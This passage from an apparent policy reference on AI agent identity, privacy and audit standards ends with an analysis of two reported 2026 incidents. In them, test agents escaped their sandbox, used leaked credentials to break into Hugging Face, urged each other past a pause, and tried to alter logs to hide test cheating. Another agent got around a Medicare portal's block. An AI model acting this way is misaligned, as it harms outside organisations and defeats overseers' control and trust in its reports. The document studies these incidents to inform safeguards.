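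*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), filed by the digital-rights group EFF with co-signers including Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI, objects to giving companies "veto power" over how people use public information on their websites. It also argues that letting website owners police the tools people use to do so would harm competition. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* calls the ruling a win for user control.

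These briefs are about the scope of a hacking law, but their argument also applies to signatures. A website that can demand a signature before it shows a page can shut out a researcher without going to court. The argument is weaker for actions that create an obligation. A journalist may need to compare hotel prices without being recognised, but a hotel has good reason to know whom to contact about a non-refundable booking.

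### The privacy objection

Flanagan worries about what identifying an agent could reveal about its user. Tracking the pages people visit already reveals a lot about them, but an agent's requests may also show what a person is trying to achieve, under what conditions, and which decisions she is willing to delegate. Someone who visits several airline websites is probably planning a trip. Her instructions to an agent might also reveal her medical condition, her budget, and that she is traveling to a job interview her employer doesn't know about.

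The risk grows if services can link one agent's activities to another's. Suppose Ana uses one agent to book a room near a hospital, a second to compare health insurance and a third to look for a job. Each site learns only what it needs, but if all three receive "ana@example.com", anyone who buys or steals their records can combine them and conclude that she is ill and wants to leave her employer. A random number would also link the records if all three sites received the same one.

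Requiring narrow authority makes the privacy problem worse. A broad scope such as "hotels.book" reveals little about the user. A more precise permission could include their travel dates, budget and need for a step-free room, and a delegation record or audit log could keep those details for years. If safety participants ask for tighter limits without specifying who may see these details, they could expose more personal information.

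Before Ana chooses a hotel, her agent may search thirty others that have no need to know who she is. A supporter of identification could reply that the hotel will learn her name anyway when she checks in, but that applies only to the hotel she chooses.

Flanagan doesn't oppose all identification. She thinks liability may be the most compelling reason for it, for example when an agent exceeds its user's travel budget. She points out that identifying software as an agent needn't identify its user, but the information exchanged to establish trust in the agent might. What a website learns during a request is therefore a separate question from what an investigator can find out after something goes wrong.

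### Ways to keep the user's name from the site

Meunier and Major's signatures identify only the agent's operator. The hotel learns the travel company's domain, but not that Ana is the customer using the agent. If she causes trouble, the hotel has to ask the company to stop her or block all its customers. The company can still see everything she does through the agent. Operator-only identity also doesn't reliably protect the privacy of people who run their own agents, because a personal domain may lead straight to its owner. A separate key address for each customer would let the hotel block only Ana, but sites could also use it to track her, as they could with an instance identifier.

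**A different pseudonym for each site.** OpenID Connect, the login standard, already supports this. A login provider can compute the identifier like this:

> pseudonym = H(site ‖ account ‖ secret)

H is a hash function, ‖ joins the values, and only the provider knows the secret. The hotel always sees the same pseudonym for Ana and can block it. The insurance site sees a different one, and the two sites can't match them from the pseudonyms alone. The provider can match them, and the sites may be able to if Ana gives both the same email address or card number.

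**Anonymous rate-limited credentials.** Rescorla and Barnes use these to hide the operator as well as the user:

1. The travel company registers with an anchor, an organisation that checks bots against a published policy. The anchor might require proof that the company exists, or a payment of 100 dollars.
2. The anchor gives the company a signed endorsement.
3. The agent proves to the hotel's website that it has a valid endorsement from this anchor, without revealing which one. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof.
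4. The proof includes a number that depends on the endorsement, the website and the current time window. If the agent tries to register twice in the same window, the number repeats and the website refuses.
5. The website issues a credential that allows a fixed number of requests.

The hotel then knows only that an approved client is calling. Even the anchor can't connect a visit to the company it endorsed. This protects privacy well during price searches, but nobody could use the credential to find out who was responsible for a disputed booking.

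The limit on requests also depends on how hard it is to get endorsements. If an anchor charges 100 dollars and checks nothing else, someone who pays 1,000 dollars can make ten times as many requests as someone who pays 100. Anchors could also become gatekeepers, since the system is most practical with few of them. Rescorla and Barnes warn that their draft hasn't yet had significant security analysis.

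Steven Adler and co-authors proposed **personhood credentials** in 2024. An issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person and gives each person only one credential. The holder can prove to a website that she is a person without revealing which one, and she appears there under a pseudonym that other websites can't link to her. The hotel could block Ana's pseudonym, and she couldn't easily get another. But it couldn't find out who she was, and people could sell or lend their credentials to bot operators. Anyone the issuer can't or won't verify would be excluded.

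**Escrowed identity.** An intermediary keeps Ana's name and gives the hotel only a reference number. It reveals the name if a court orders it to, much as the authorities can look up a car's owner from its licence plate. Sites could track Ana by a number that stayed the same, so the intermediary should use a new one for each task. This is the only one of the five approaches designed to lead an investigator to the user while hiding her from the site. It also creates a database that criminals and governments will want. The intermediary could split the key to its records with a second organisation so that neither could open them alone, but one government might be able to compel both.

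The first row of the table shows an agent that browses as its user, for comparison.

| Approach | What the site learns | Who can trace the user | Can the site block one user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent uses Ana's own login | Ana's account, but perhaps not that an agent is using it | The site | Yes, but this blocks Ana herself too |
| Operator-only identity | The domain behind the agent | The operator, if it keeps records | No, it has to ask the operator |
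| Pseudonym for each site | A lasting pseudonym | The login provider | Yes, until she opens another account |
| Anonymous rate-limited credential | Which anchor approved the client | Nobody, from the credential alone | No, but it can limit each client's requests |
| Personhood credential | That a real person is involved, and her pseudonym for this site | Nobody, if the design works as intended | Yes, as long as she has only one credential |
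| Escrowed identity | A reference number | The intermediary, which may have to tell a court | Only through the intermediary |

None of these suits every request. Ana's agent could search for prices with an anonymous credential or none. When it books a room, it could sign as its operator and add an escrowed reference to Ana. The hotel could then contact the operator the same night to stop the agent, and would need Ana's name only if the dispute went to court. But IP addresses and browser details may identify a visitor whatever credential the agent uses.

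### Sample wording for privacy

The following wording was written for this reference. It would fit best in the group's planned guidance on operations, which the charter says will also address effects on the openness of the web.

> (1) A website SHOULD NOT require an agent to identify itself or its operator to read pages that it shows to anonymous visitors. It MAY limit the number of requests. (2) A signature, a key or the address of a key MUST NOT let two websites recognise the same user. (3) An operator that signs requests MUST publish, alongside its keys, a way to reach someone who can stop the agent and, if a company runs the agent, the company's legal name. (4) If an agent makes a purchase or another binding commitment, its operator MUST be able to determine later which user the agent acted for. The operator MUST NOT disclose the user's identity to the website without the user's consent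 or a valid legal order.

Websites that pay for heavy bot traffic will object to the first clause. Rescorla and Barnes cite a report that bots account for about 35% of Wikimedia's traffic. The clause still lets websites limit that traffic, and anonymous credentials could help them do so without learning who is sending the requests. It is a SHOULD NOT rather than a MUST NOT so that a website under attack can make an exception.

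The second clause is a problem for someone who runs an agent at home and signs with a personal domain. A working group might exempt people who choose to do this, provided they can still read public pages without signing. The Signature Agent Card would be a natural place for the contact details in the third clause.

The fourth clause keeps the user's name out of the signature, but some participants may still argue that the clause concerns end users and so falls outside the charter. In that case, it could go to the OAuth working group as a condition on issuing tokens to agents. The clause also doesn't specify which country's legal orders count. An operator in Estonia might receive an order from a foreign government that wants to identify a journalist, and the operator would need to be free to refuse.

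## The proposed IETF working group on auditing agents

An operator can later find out which user its agent acted for only if it kept records, and settling a dispute usually requires records from other companies too. In May 2026 Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of Fraunhofer SIT, a German research institute, proposed an IETF working group called AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability) to standardise such records. Their first draft, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), starts from the problem that an ordinary log may contain "payment executed" but not what the user asked for or who passed on the authority to pay.

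### From Vienna to San Francisco

Kühlewind and Birkholz announced the draft and a proposed charter on 19 May. They asked for comments by that Friday, the deadline to request a Birds of a Feather (BoF) session at the July meeting in Vienna. The IETF uses BoF sessions to test whether a topic deserves a working group. Pam Dingle of Microsoft joined Kühlewind and Birkholz as a proponent of the request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), which listed an estimated audience of 100. Kühlewind last revised the request on 28 May. The IETF declined it on 6 July, and its history page gives no reason.

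A BoF of this kind has to show enough consensus, enough energy and a tight enough scope for a new group (Wood, *Birds of a Feather at IETF 126 Vienna*, 2026). People can agree on the need for a group and still reject its scope. At a Vienna BoF on how agents communicate, participants favoured forming a group by 154 to 51 but opposed the initial scope by 124 to 38 (IETF, draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*, 2026).

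The IETF gave AUDIT a 90-minute session in November, at IETF 127 in San Francisco. The agenda excluded presentations of solution drafts and reserved 40 minutes for the charter and its scope. Three speakers had five minutes each to describe a use case, covering end users, companies that set up cloud services, and the auditing of audio and text. The agenda ended with the chairs' questions to the room and the area director's next steps. The outcome is not known.

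### The records of Ana's booking

When Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) revised their draft in September, they dropped "AI" from the title, now *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, because the design would also work for other software that passes on authority. They also added a case much like Ana's. A user asks for a cheap flight, three companies' agents handle the request, and he ends up with a business-class ticket that he can't cancel. He wants a refund but can't tell whose agent made the mistake.

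In their design, no central observer watches the agents. Each party records its own part, using four types of record:

- Interaction records contain prompts, replies and approvals.
- Delegation records show who gave which authority to whom, and with what limits.
- Action records show what happened at the service. The service has to record the request that it received, whatever the agent reports.
- Authorization transition records show changes in permission, such as a grant or a revocation.

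Suppose everyone involved in Ana's 1,150-euro booking kept such records. The draft doesn't assign the fourth type of record to a particular party, but her authorization server is the obvious choice.

| Party | Type | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's travel app | Interaction | 13:55, Ana writes "Book a trip for under 800 euros" |
| Authorization server | Authorization transition | 13:56, Ana approves "hotels.search" and "hotels.book" for the travel agent |
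| Travel agent | Delegation | 14:00, passes "hotels.search" to the hotel finder until 14:10 |
| Hotel finder | Action | 14:02, searches for rooms |
| Hotel | Action | 14:02, books a non-refundable room for the hotel finder, whose token permits "hotels.book" |

The hotel finder's record contradicts the hotel's, so at least one of them is wrong. The travel agent claims to have passed on only a search, but the hotel received a token that permitted a booking. Either the travel agent shared its own token or a server issued one that was too broad. An investigator would still have to find out which, but would know to check the travel agent and the servers that issue tokens.

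In the format that Kühlewind and Birkholz use for their examples, the hotel's record might look like this:

```json
{
  "event_id": "act-31",
  "trace_id": "trip-7c2e",
  "parent_id": "del-12",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-07T14:02:00Z",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "hotel-finder.example" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "ana@example.com" },
  "action": {
    "type": "api_call",
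    "target": "booking.hotel.example",
    "operation": "create_booking"
  },
  "authorization": { "scope": ["hotels.search", "hotels.book"] }
}
```

Every record of the trip has the same "trace_id". The "parent_id" points to the event that led to the recorded one, so an investigator can trace the booking back to the handover and then to Ana's instruction. The record leaves out the main point of Ana's dispute, the price, because the sample format has no field for it. Kühlewind and Birkholz treat the field names as placeholders, so a working group could easily add fields for the terms of a purchase.

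More confusingly, the sample token names the agent in "sub" and the user only in the new audit data, although Kühlewind and Birkholz write elsewhere that a human user belongs in "sub". A hotel that ignored the audit data would not learn that Ana was involved.

The links also depend on every agent passing the identifiers along. The hotel finder can't change them inside a signed token, but in an ordinary HTTP header it can leave them out or make up new ones. Nothing would then connect the booking to Ana's instruction. At the Vienna BoF, Brian Trammell said that companies already pass such identifiers between their own programs, and this works in closed environments but not in open ones. Ana's trip involves several companies, so it takes place in an open environment.

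### Evidence about the software

A record can include attestation, which is evidence of what software was running when the record was made. The draft takes its method from the IETF's Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) group. The machine that runs the hotel finder measures the program and its settings and signs the result. A separate verifier compares the measurements with the expected values and signs its conclusion, which the record includes or links to. An investigator could then check that the hotel finder was running an approved version at 14:02, but could not learn from this evidence why its language model made the booking.

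Attestation is optional, and the hotel finder could sign its own records instead. To stop a compromised agent from forging or dropping its own audit trail, Sato (2026), in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, proposes a separate "governance kernel" that runs in an attested environment and creates and signs the records without help from the agent or its operator. Sato was promoting his own draft, but the separation makes sense. The kernel would record whatever the agent does through it, but an agent that found a stray key and a way around the kernel could act without leaving a record there.

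### What an append-only log can reveal

Someone may also change a record after a dispute begins. Suppose the travel company edits its 14:00 record to read "hotels.search and hotels.book", so that the hotel finder appears to have had permission. Linking the records by hash makes such an edit visible. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the records, the log computes

> h₁ = H(r₁)
>
> hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two values. Each hash depends on all the records before it, so editing the second record changes h₂ and every later hash.

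This doesn't help if the travel company holds the only copy, because it can edit the record, recompute all the hashes and present a consistent log. The edit can be detected only if someone outside the company has kept an earlier hash. The design by Kühlewind and Birkholz uses receipts for this purpose, an idea taken from the IETF's group on supply chain integrity, transparency and trust (SCITT). A party sends a signed record, or just its hash, to an independent transparency log, which returns a receipt that ties the record to a position in the log. If anyone edits the record later, it no longer matches the receipt.

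The log's operator might cheat by showing Ana one history and the hotel another. Witnesses can detect this by each collecting the log's latest hash and comparing what they received. For systems that need such protection, Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering each record with several logs and checking that the logs agree.

| What goes wrong | Can the log reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The travel company edits a registered record | Yes, the record no longer matches its receipt |
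| The log's operator deletes a record | Yes, if someone kept the receipt or a later hash |
| The operator shows people different histories | Only if they or their witnesses compare hashes |
| The hotel finder registers a false record | No, but the hotel's record may contradict it |
| The hotel finder registers nothing | No, but the hotel's record will have no counterpart |
| The hotel finder and the hotel both leave out the booking | No |

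In the last three cases the log works correctly and preserves whatever it received. A record that nobody submitted leaves no gap in the chain. The main defence against lies and omissions is therefore other parties' records, which are useful only if those parties are independent. If one company owned both the hotel finder and the booking site, two matching records would prove little. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with operators who all collude.

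The September draft also lets each agent run its own store and send copies of its records to the agent it is dealing with, over their existing connection. The travel company would then hold the hotel finder's records as well as its own, and could detect a later edit without paying for an outside log. But according to the draft, accountability requires an independent auditing service, and a store run by the agent's own operator is not independent. The draft requires registration only for "consequential" records and doesn't define the word, so a working group would have to decide which actions need an independent service.

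### Overlap with other groups

AUDIT would build on the work of many other groups. The BoF request lists OAuth, WIMSE, SCITT, RATS and the groups responsible for HTTP and bot signatures as overlapping. The proponents expect a new HTTP header, possible changes to OAuth tokens and a new data model for records. Thomas Fossati, who saw the charter early, thought the overlap was "both good and bad" and advised the proponents to alert the other groups, which they did that day.

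Fossati also asked whether the group would define new ways of identifying agents. Kühlewind clearly said no and explained that she had added a sentence to the charter to that effect. Dick Brooks, continuing the exchange in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (Brooks, 2026), agreed that the identifiers should come from elsewhere but wanted them to be available to anyone who runs a transparency log, and he recommended his own.

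Leaving identity to other groups keeps the scope small but leaves a gap, which Naveed Ihsanullah described at the Vienna BoF. He argued that an audit is worth building only if it can identify who was responsible for the agent, and pointed out that sessions end and credentials expire. OAuth and WIMSE provide credentials for software while it runs, and he asked which group would provide a lasting record of the owner. The minutes don't record an answer. If WIMSE doesn't add an owner record to its agent draft, AUDIT's records could be well preserved but trace an agent's actions only to an identifier nobody recognises.

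### Services without OAuth

Kieran Sweeney (2026), an engineer at a start-up that works on delegated credentials, objected that the charter fits services with a full OAuth server and neglects the rest. A consumer's agent may shop on dozens of retail sites that rely only on a session cookie, the small file that keeps a browser logged in. He asked for evidence tied to the contents of an action, whatever login the site uses, and for guidance on chains in which some steps use cookies or API keys.

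Kühlewind (2026) replied that joining delegation chains was out of scope. She agreed that other mechanisms were worth considering. She said the architecture should work with them and that nothing in the charter contradicted this.

If Ana's agent books through the hotel's website with her cookie, the hotel can record the room, the price and the time. But its record would name only Ana, and it would have no "parent_id" unless the agent supplied one. A bot signature could add the operator's domain. No group has clearly taken on connecting that domain, the cookie and Ana's instruction, so a safety organisation could usefully write this up as a use case. Sweeney's first request would also put the missing price into the hotel's record.

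### What the records would reveal about Ana

Interaction records are the most sensitive because they contain what people tell their agents. In their privacy section, Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that registering this text could expose it to far more people than saw the original conversation. They want later specifications to let a record contain only a hash of the conversation, with the text stored under tighter control. The company could then delete the text without breaking the log.

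A plain hash may not hide a short prompt. Someone who suspects that Ana wrote "Book a trip for under 800 euros" can hash that sentence and look for a match. Adding a secret random number to the text before hashing prevents this, but the company has to keep the number for investigators.

Even without any text, a receipt shows that something happened at a certain time. The shared trace identifier could also let companies connect Ana's activity across sites. The draft proposes encrypting the identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it, or using a different one for each service. When a request passes from one company to another, Kühlewind and Birkholz would allow a meaningless reference to replace the names of earlier agents. The company where the request began would keep the key linking the reference to those names. Each of these measures lets one party reconnect the records, and an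 investigation would stall if that party refused or had lost the key.

### Building blocks without a policy

According to the May charter, the group "will not define auditing policies or compliance frameworks" but will supply technical building blocks for them. This limit is sensible because a duty to keep logs in a voluntary standard would bind only companies that chose to accept it. Countries also disagree about how long a business may keep personal data, so no single worldwide period would suit them all.

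Some laws already create a demand for the building blocks. Kühlewind and Birkholz cite the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act on company accounts and the EU's second Payment Services Directive as rules under which transactions must be attributable, authorised and auditable. A common format would make it easier to comply with such rules when an agent makes the payment. Three questions would remain for lawmakers, or for contracts between the companies:

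| Question | What the standard could provide | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| How long must a company keep a record? | A field for the deletion date | The date |
| Who may read it? | Encryption for a chosen auditor, and a way to search records | Whether Ana, the hotel or a regulator can demand access |
| Who has to keep records? | A format for each party | Whether anyone has to use it |

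Each of these could decide Ana's case. If she disputes the charge after 45 days and the hotel deletes its records after 30, the receipt will prove that a record with a certain hash existed, but nobody will be able to read that record. Even if the hotel finder's operator has kept all its records, it may refuse to show them to her. The September draft says that auditing should let a user check whether a chain of agents acted as claimed, but nothing in it entitles her to see the records. The tool for searching the records is an optional work item that includes access controls.

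If safety participants asked the group to set a retention period, it would probably reject the request as out of scope. They could do better by asking for fields and functions that a later law would need. The draft charter also includes a planned document on good practice in operating audits, with guidance on redaction, retention and disclosure. That document could contain recommendations even if the group can't set firm rules.

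### Sample wording for an audit record

The wording below is this reference's own.

> (1) A service that carries out a purchase or other binding action for an agent MUST record the request as received, including the price and other terms, the time, and the permission or login it relied on. (2) Every record after the user's instruction MUST identify the earlier record that led to it, or state that the party received no such link. A record of an agent's action MUST include the reference to the agent's accountable owner if the party received one. (3) Within five minutes of a binding action, each party MUST deposit a hash of its record with at least one organisation it does not control. The hash input MUST include a secret random value, and the deposit MUST NOT contain prompts or personal details. (4) Each record MUST state when its holder intends to delete it and where the user or an investigator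 can ask for it. (5) A holder MUST be able to release one record without revealing others, in a form the recipient can check without trusting the holder.

Small businesses will object to the cost of the deposit. The text therefore doesn't require a transparency log, and a family-run hotel could send the hash to its payment processor along with the charge. Five minutes may be too short for a service that loses its connection, and Kühlewind and Birkholz allow registration to wait until the network permits. Any such exception should require the party to record the delay, because the party could rewrite the record before registering it.

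The fourth clause is meant to stay within the charter, since it makes each company's retention policy visible without dictating what that policy must be. A company could still state that it deletes everything after a day, but an insurer or business partner could see that beforehand and refuse to deal with its agents. A legislature that wanted a six-month minimum would have a field to check.

The clauses belong in the planned data model, because the May charter puts it on the standards track and the good-practice document would have less force. If the IETF doesn't form the group, the best alternative is the agent draft that WIMSE adopted, which already lists what an audit log MUST record. The price, the link to the earlier record and the deletion date could be added to that list without a new working group.

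## What the requirements would have changed in two incidents of 2026

Ana's hotel finder did more than it should have, but its authority began with her approval. In two incidents in 2026, agents run by OpenAI entered other organisations' systems without anyone's permission. In June, one opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. In July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both incidents are hard tests for the four requirements because the agents didn't get in by asking for authority.

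### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had left off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they got online through an internal server that supplied software packages, then looked for answers to the test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published alongside it on 26 August.

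| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package server. An internal team notices some of this at about the same time. |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advise that nobody needs to stop it. |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the package server offline and revokes the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | The tests resume on a rebuilt server. |
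| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shares them with other agents. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected. |
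| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly. |

The research institute METR found that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The damage to customers was small for an attack on that scale. Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), lists five datasets as the only customer content the agents accessed, all apparently connected to the tests.

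### A verifiable chain at Hugging Face

A rule requiring each agent's token to name the agent's operator wouldn't have kept these agents out, because they used Hugging Face users' credentials, along with flaws in the company's software. Tracing those credentials would have led to people who had no part in the attack.

The companies identified OpenAI by comparing what each had found. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on a third company's service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this as the moment when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server during its investigation.

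That was four days after the disclosure and nine days after the break-in began. A contact address attached to the server's name might have saved some of that time, though this is conjecture, and Hugging Face would have had to notice the name early and recognise its importance.

The case for separate identities is stronger inside OpenAI. Many test runs shared one credential for the package server, so it couldn't show which run had sent a request. An identity for each run would probably have helped responders in June and early July find the agents involved and stop only those.

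The agents also had no reliable way to check each other's authority. One of them reasoned that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on an improvised message board, and the first took this as permission and continued. Under the attenuation rule, an agent with no authority over Hugging Face's systems can't give any to another agent. But the rule would have made a difference only if software outside the model had enforced it, because the first agent accepted a message from a sender whose authority it couldn't check.

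Identifying OpenAI as the operator didn't settle what consequences it should face. Schneier asked why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law Amazon used against Perplexity. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, but its chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

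### Limits, revocation and records at Hugging Face

Expiry is the requirement most likely to have blocked this route. The 14 credentials still worked when an agent found them in a public dataset. If they had lasted only a day, most would probably have been useless by then. However, agents in other OpenAI training runs had used one exposed Hugging Face credential on 13 May and found six more on 26 May, so the July agents might have kept looking for others. A rule about agents' tokens also wouldn't have covered these credentials, because Hugging Face had issued them to its users.

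The effect of narrow authority is easier to see after the agents got inside. One agent obtained a temporary credential for a single Hugging Face machine. The agent could read information about that machine, but Hugging Face's systems refused its attempts to read more widely. Another agent found a credential for a tool that manages access to many systems, and used it to get administrator-level access to a group of machines. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one machine to controlling machines in several groups. Narrower internal credentials would probably have slowed the agents, but the agents were also exploiting software flaws, which limits on credentials don't fix.

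OpenAI tested the revocation requirement in practice. On 5 July it revoked the agents' credentials, then removed the shared credential from new test runs. By 8 July the agents were online again through another flaw and leaving each other messages through requests that needed no credential. Revocation closed one route but didn't stop the agents, because the tests resumed before OpenAI had found the other routes.

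On 13 July, agents also obtained the key that the package server used to sign administrator tokens. Six days later, agents in a separate test found material left over from this and used it to make a new administrator token. Cancelling a token does little good if its holder can make another, so the company has to replace the key as well. The same would apply to the signing key of an authorization server in Ana's chain.

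Earlier detection would have mattered more than faster revocation, because nobody can revoke a credential they don't know is compromised. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attackers moved through its systems over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions, and it used AI tools to reconstruct the attack from those records in hours instead of days. The log showed what the agents had done but not who ran them. That became clear only when the two companies compared evidence. A common audit format might have made the comparison quicker, but the agents had no reason to pass on the identifiers that link one company's records to another's.

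OpenAI's report supports keeping records out of an agent's reach. Some agents tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the software marking the test. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately used.

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A record of the accountable owner wouldn't have solved this, because on 27 June people on duty were already looking at the activity and chose not to stop it. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Safety participants therefore have reason to ask what an owner must do after a warning, as well as who the owner is.

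OpenAI also estimates that if monitoring of the models' written reasoning had covered these tests, it would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this estimate after the incident, using monitors it had improved. If the estimate is right, a safeguard unrelated to authentication would have done more to prevent the attack than any of the four requirements.

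### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending made a routine request for data from a portal that academics use for Medicare statistics. When the portal blocked access to some information, the agent bypassed the block and opened non-public files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI reported that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

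OpenAI learned of the access in August, during a review of its models' behaviour that followed the Hugging Face break-in. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the access public on 24 September and criticised the delay. The investigation will also examine why the government's own systems hadn't detected the access (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts, reports delays on the government's side too.

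| Requirement | Likely effect on the Medicare incident | How firm this is |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable chain | It wouldn't have prevented the access. An operator's signature could have pointed to OpenAI if the government had noticed the access first. | The second part is conjecture, because the government didn't notice. |
| Narrow authority that expires | The portal had already refused the request, so a narrower token would have made no difference. A rule at OpenAI that confined the agent to public pages might have stopped it. | The refusal is documented. The effect of a rule at OpenAI is conjecture. |
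| Prompt revocation | No difference. | Firm for the period before August, when neither side knew there was anything to revoke. |
| Audit trail | It wouldn't have prevented the access, but an earlier review of OpenAI's records could have revealed it sooner. | Fairly firm, since OpenAI's own review found it. |

A bot signature might have been easier to get here than at Hugging Face. The agent started with an ordinary visit to a public website, and OpenAI could have had its software sign every request, whatever the model was trying to do. The portal's log might then have contained OpenAI's domain from the first page onwards, though somebody would still have had to read the log to notice it.

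Attribution also wasn't the main problem, because the government learned of the access and of OpenAI's role at the same time. The 84 days consist of two delays. OpenAI found the access at some point in August, after it had gone unnoticed for 44 to 74 days, and then took another 10 to 40 days to notify the government. Better records could have shortened the first delay but not the second, because by then OpenAI knew which agent and which website were involved.

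None of the four requirements obliges an operator to notify anyone. An owner record helps a website find the operator, but in this incident the operator had to contact the website. A deadline for notice would have to come from a law or a contract, though a standard could specify where to send it.

### Agents that present no credentials of their own

The two incidents show a limit of authentication standards. A standard can specify how an authorization server issues a token and what a service must check when an agent presents it. But if an agent uses someone else's credential or exploits a software flaw, no server records a handover of authority, so there is no delegation chain to follow.

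| What the agent uses | What the service can see | What still helps |
|---|---|---|
| A token issued to the agent | The agent, its user and possibly its operator | All four requirements |
| A credential that belongs to someone else | The credential's owner | Expiry, narrow limits, revocation and records of unusual activity |
| A token forged with a stolen signing key | Whatever the forger chose to write | Replacing the key, and records kept elsewhere |
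| A flaw that lets it in without a credential | An anonymous request | Fixing the flaw, and the records of the service and the operator |

The Hugging Face attack involved more than one of these. In the Medicare incident, Marles described the agent as "scaling the fence", which suggests that it got around the portal's controls without a credential, although he was speaking loosely.

Services could refuse any agent that doesn't identify itself, but at Hugging Face this rule would have had to apply to everyone, because the agents presented valid user credentials and could pass for those users. The company could instead tie each credential to a private key, so that a copy from a public dataset would be useless. This might have blocked the agents' first steps on 11 July, but it would also inconvenience users who put a simple token in a script. The agents might have found another way in, since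 they were already discovering new flaws.

A refusal rule would have helped less with the Medicare portal, because the portal did refuse the agent and the agent got around the refusal. Requiring every visitor to identify themselves would also have made access harder for the researchers the portal is meant for.

The reply is stronger for services that perform valuable actions. If hotels refused bookings from agents without a verifiable operator, honest companies would have a reason to register their agents, and the remaining anonymous requests would deserve closer checks. That would help with disputes like Ana's, but a determined agent could still look for a leaked password.

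The requirements can also apply to the operator's own systems. OpenAI could give each test run its own identity and narrow credentials that it can cancel separately, and keep logs that the agents can't change. These measures don't depend on the agent presenting itself honestly to Hugging Face. In its July announcement, updated later that month, OpenAI (2026) reports that agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the attack. OpenAI found these accounts in its own review and promised to notify the services.

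This works only if the operator investigates and tells others what it finds. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it thought the agents might be running on an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and operate. If so, the attacker would have had little reason to keep useful logs, and perhaps nobody would have come forward to compare evidence.

### Why two incidents can't give a rate

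Both incidents became public after an agent had got past a barrier, so looking only at such cases underestimates how often the requirements would help and can't prove them useless. A booking that fails because an agent's token permits only searches doesn't make the news, and neither does a dispute that two companies settle quickly because their records name the agent and its operator.

The two cases aren't independent either. Both involved OpenAI's models, and OpenAI found the Medicare access because it was reviewing its models' behaviour after the Hugging Face incident. The Hugging Face agents were also running with reduced safeguards on a test in which they were invited to find security flaws, which is very different from an everyday task such as booking a hotel.

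Even a random sample of two incidents would show little about how often the agent in an incident presents no credential of its own. If this were true of 22% of agent incidents, the chance of finding it in both would be about 5% (0.22² ≈ 0.05). With 5% as the cutoff, finding it in both would therefore be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 22% to 100%.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That is a better starting point, but many of them may not have involved access to another organisation's systems, and a list of failures doesn't show how many agents worked without trouble. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers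 lead or review investigations of the worst ones. If those investigations recorded what credential each agent presented, whose it was and how long it stayed valid, safety participants could estimate how many incidents each requirement might have affected.
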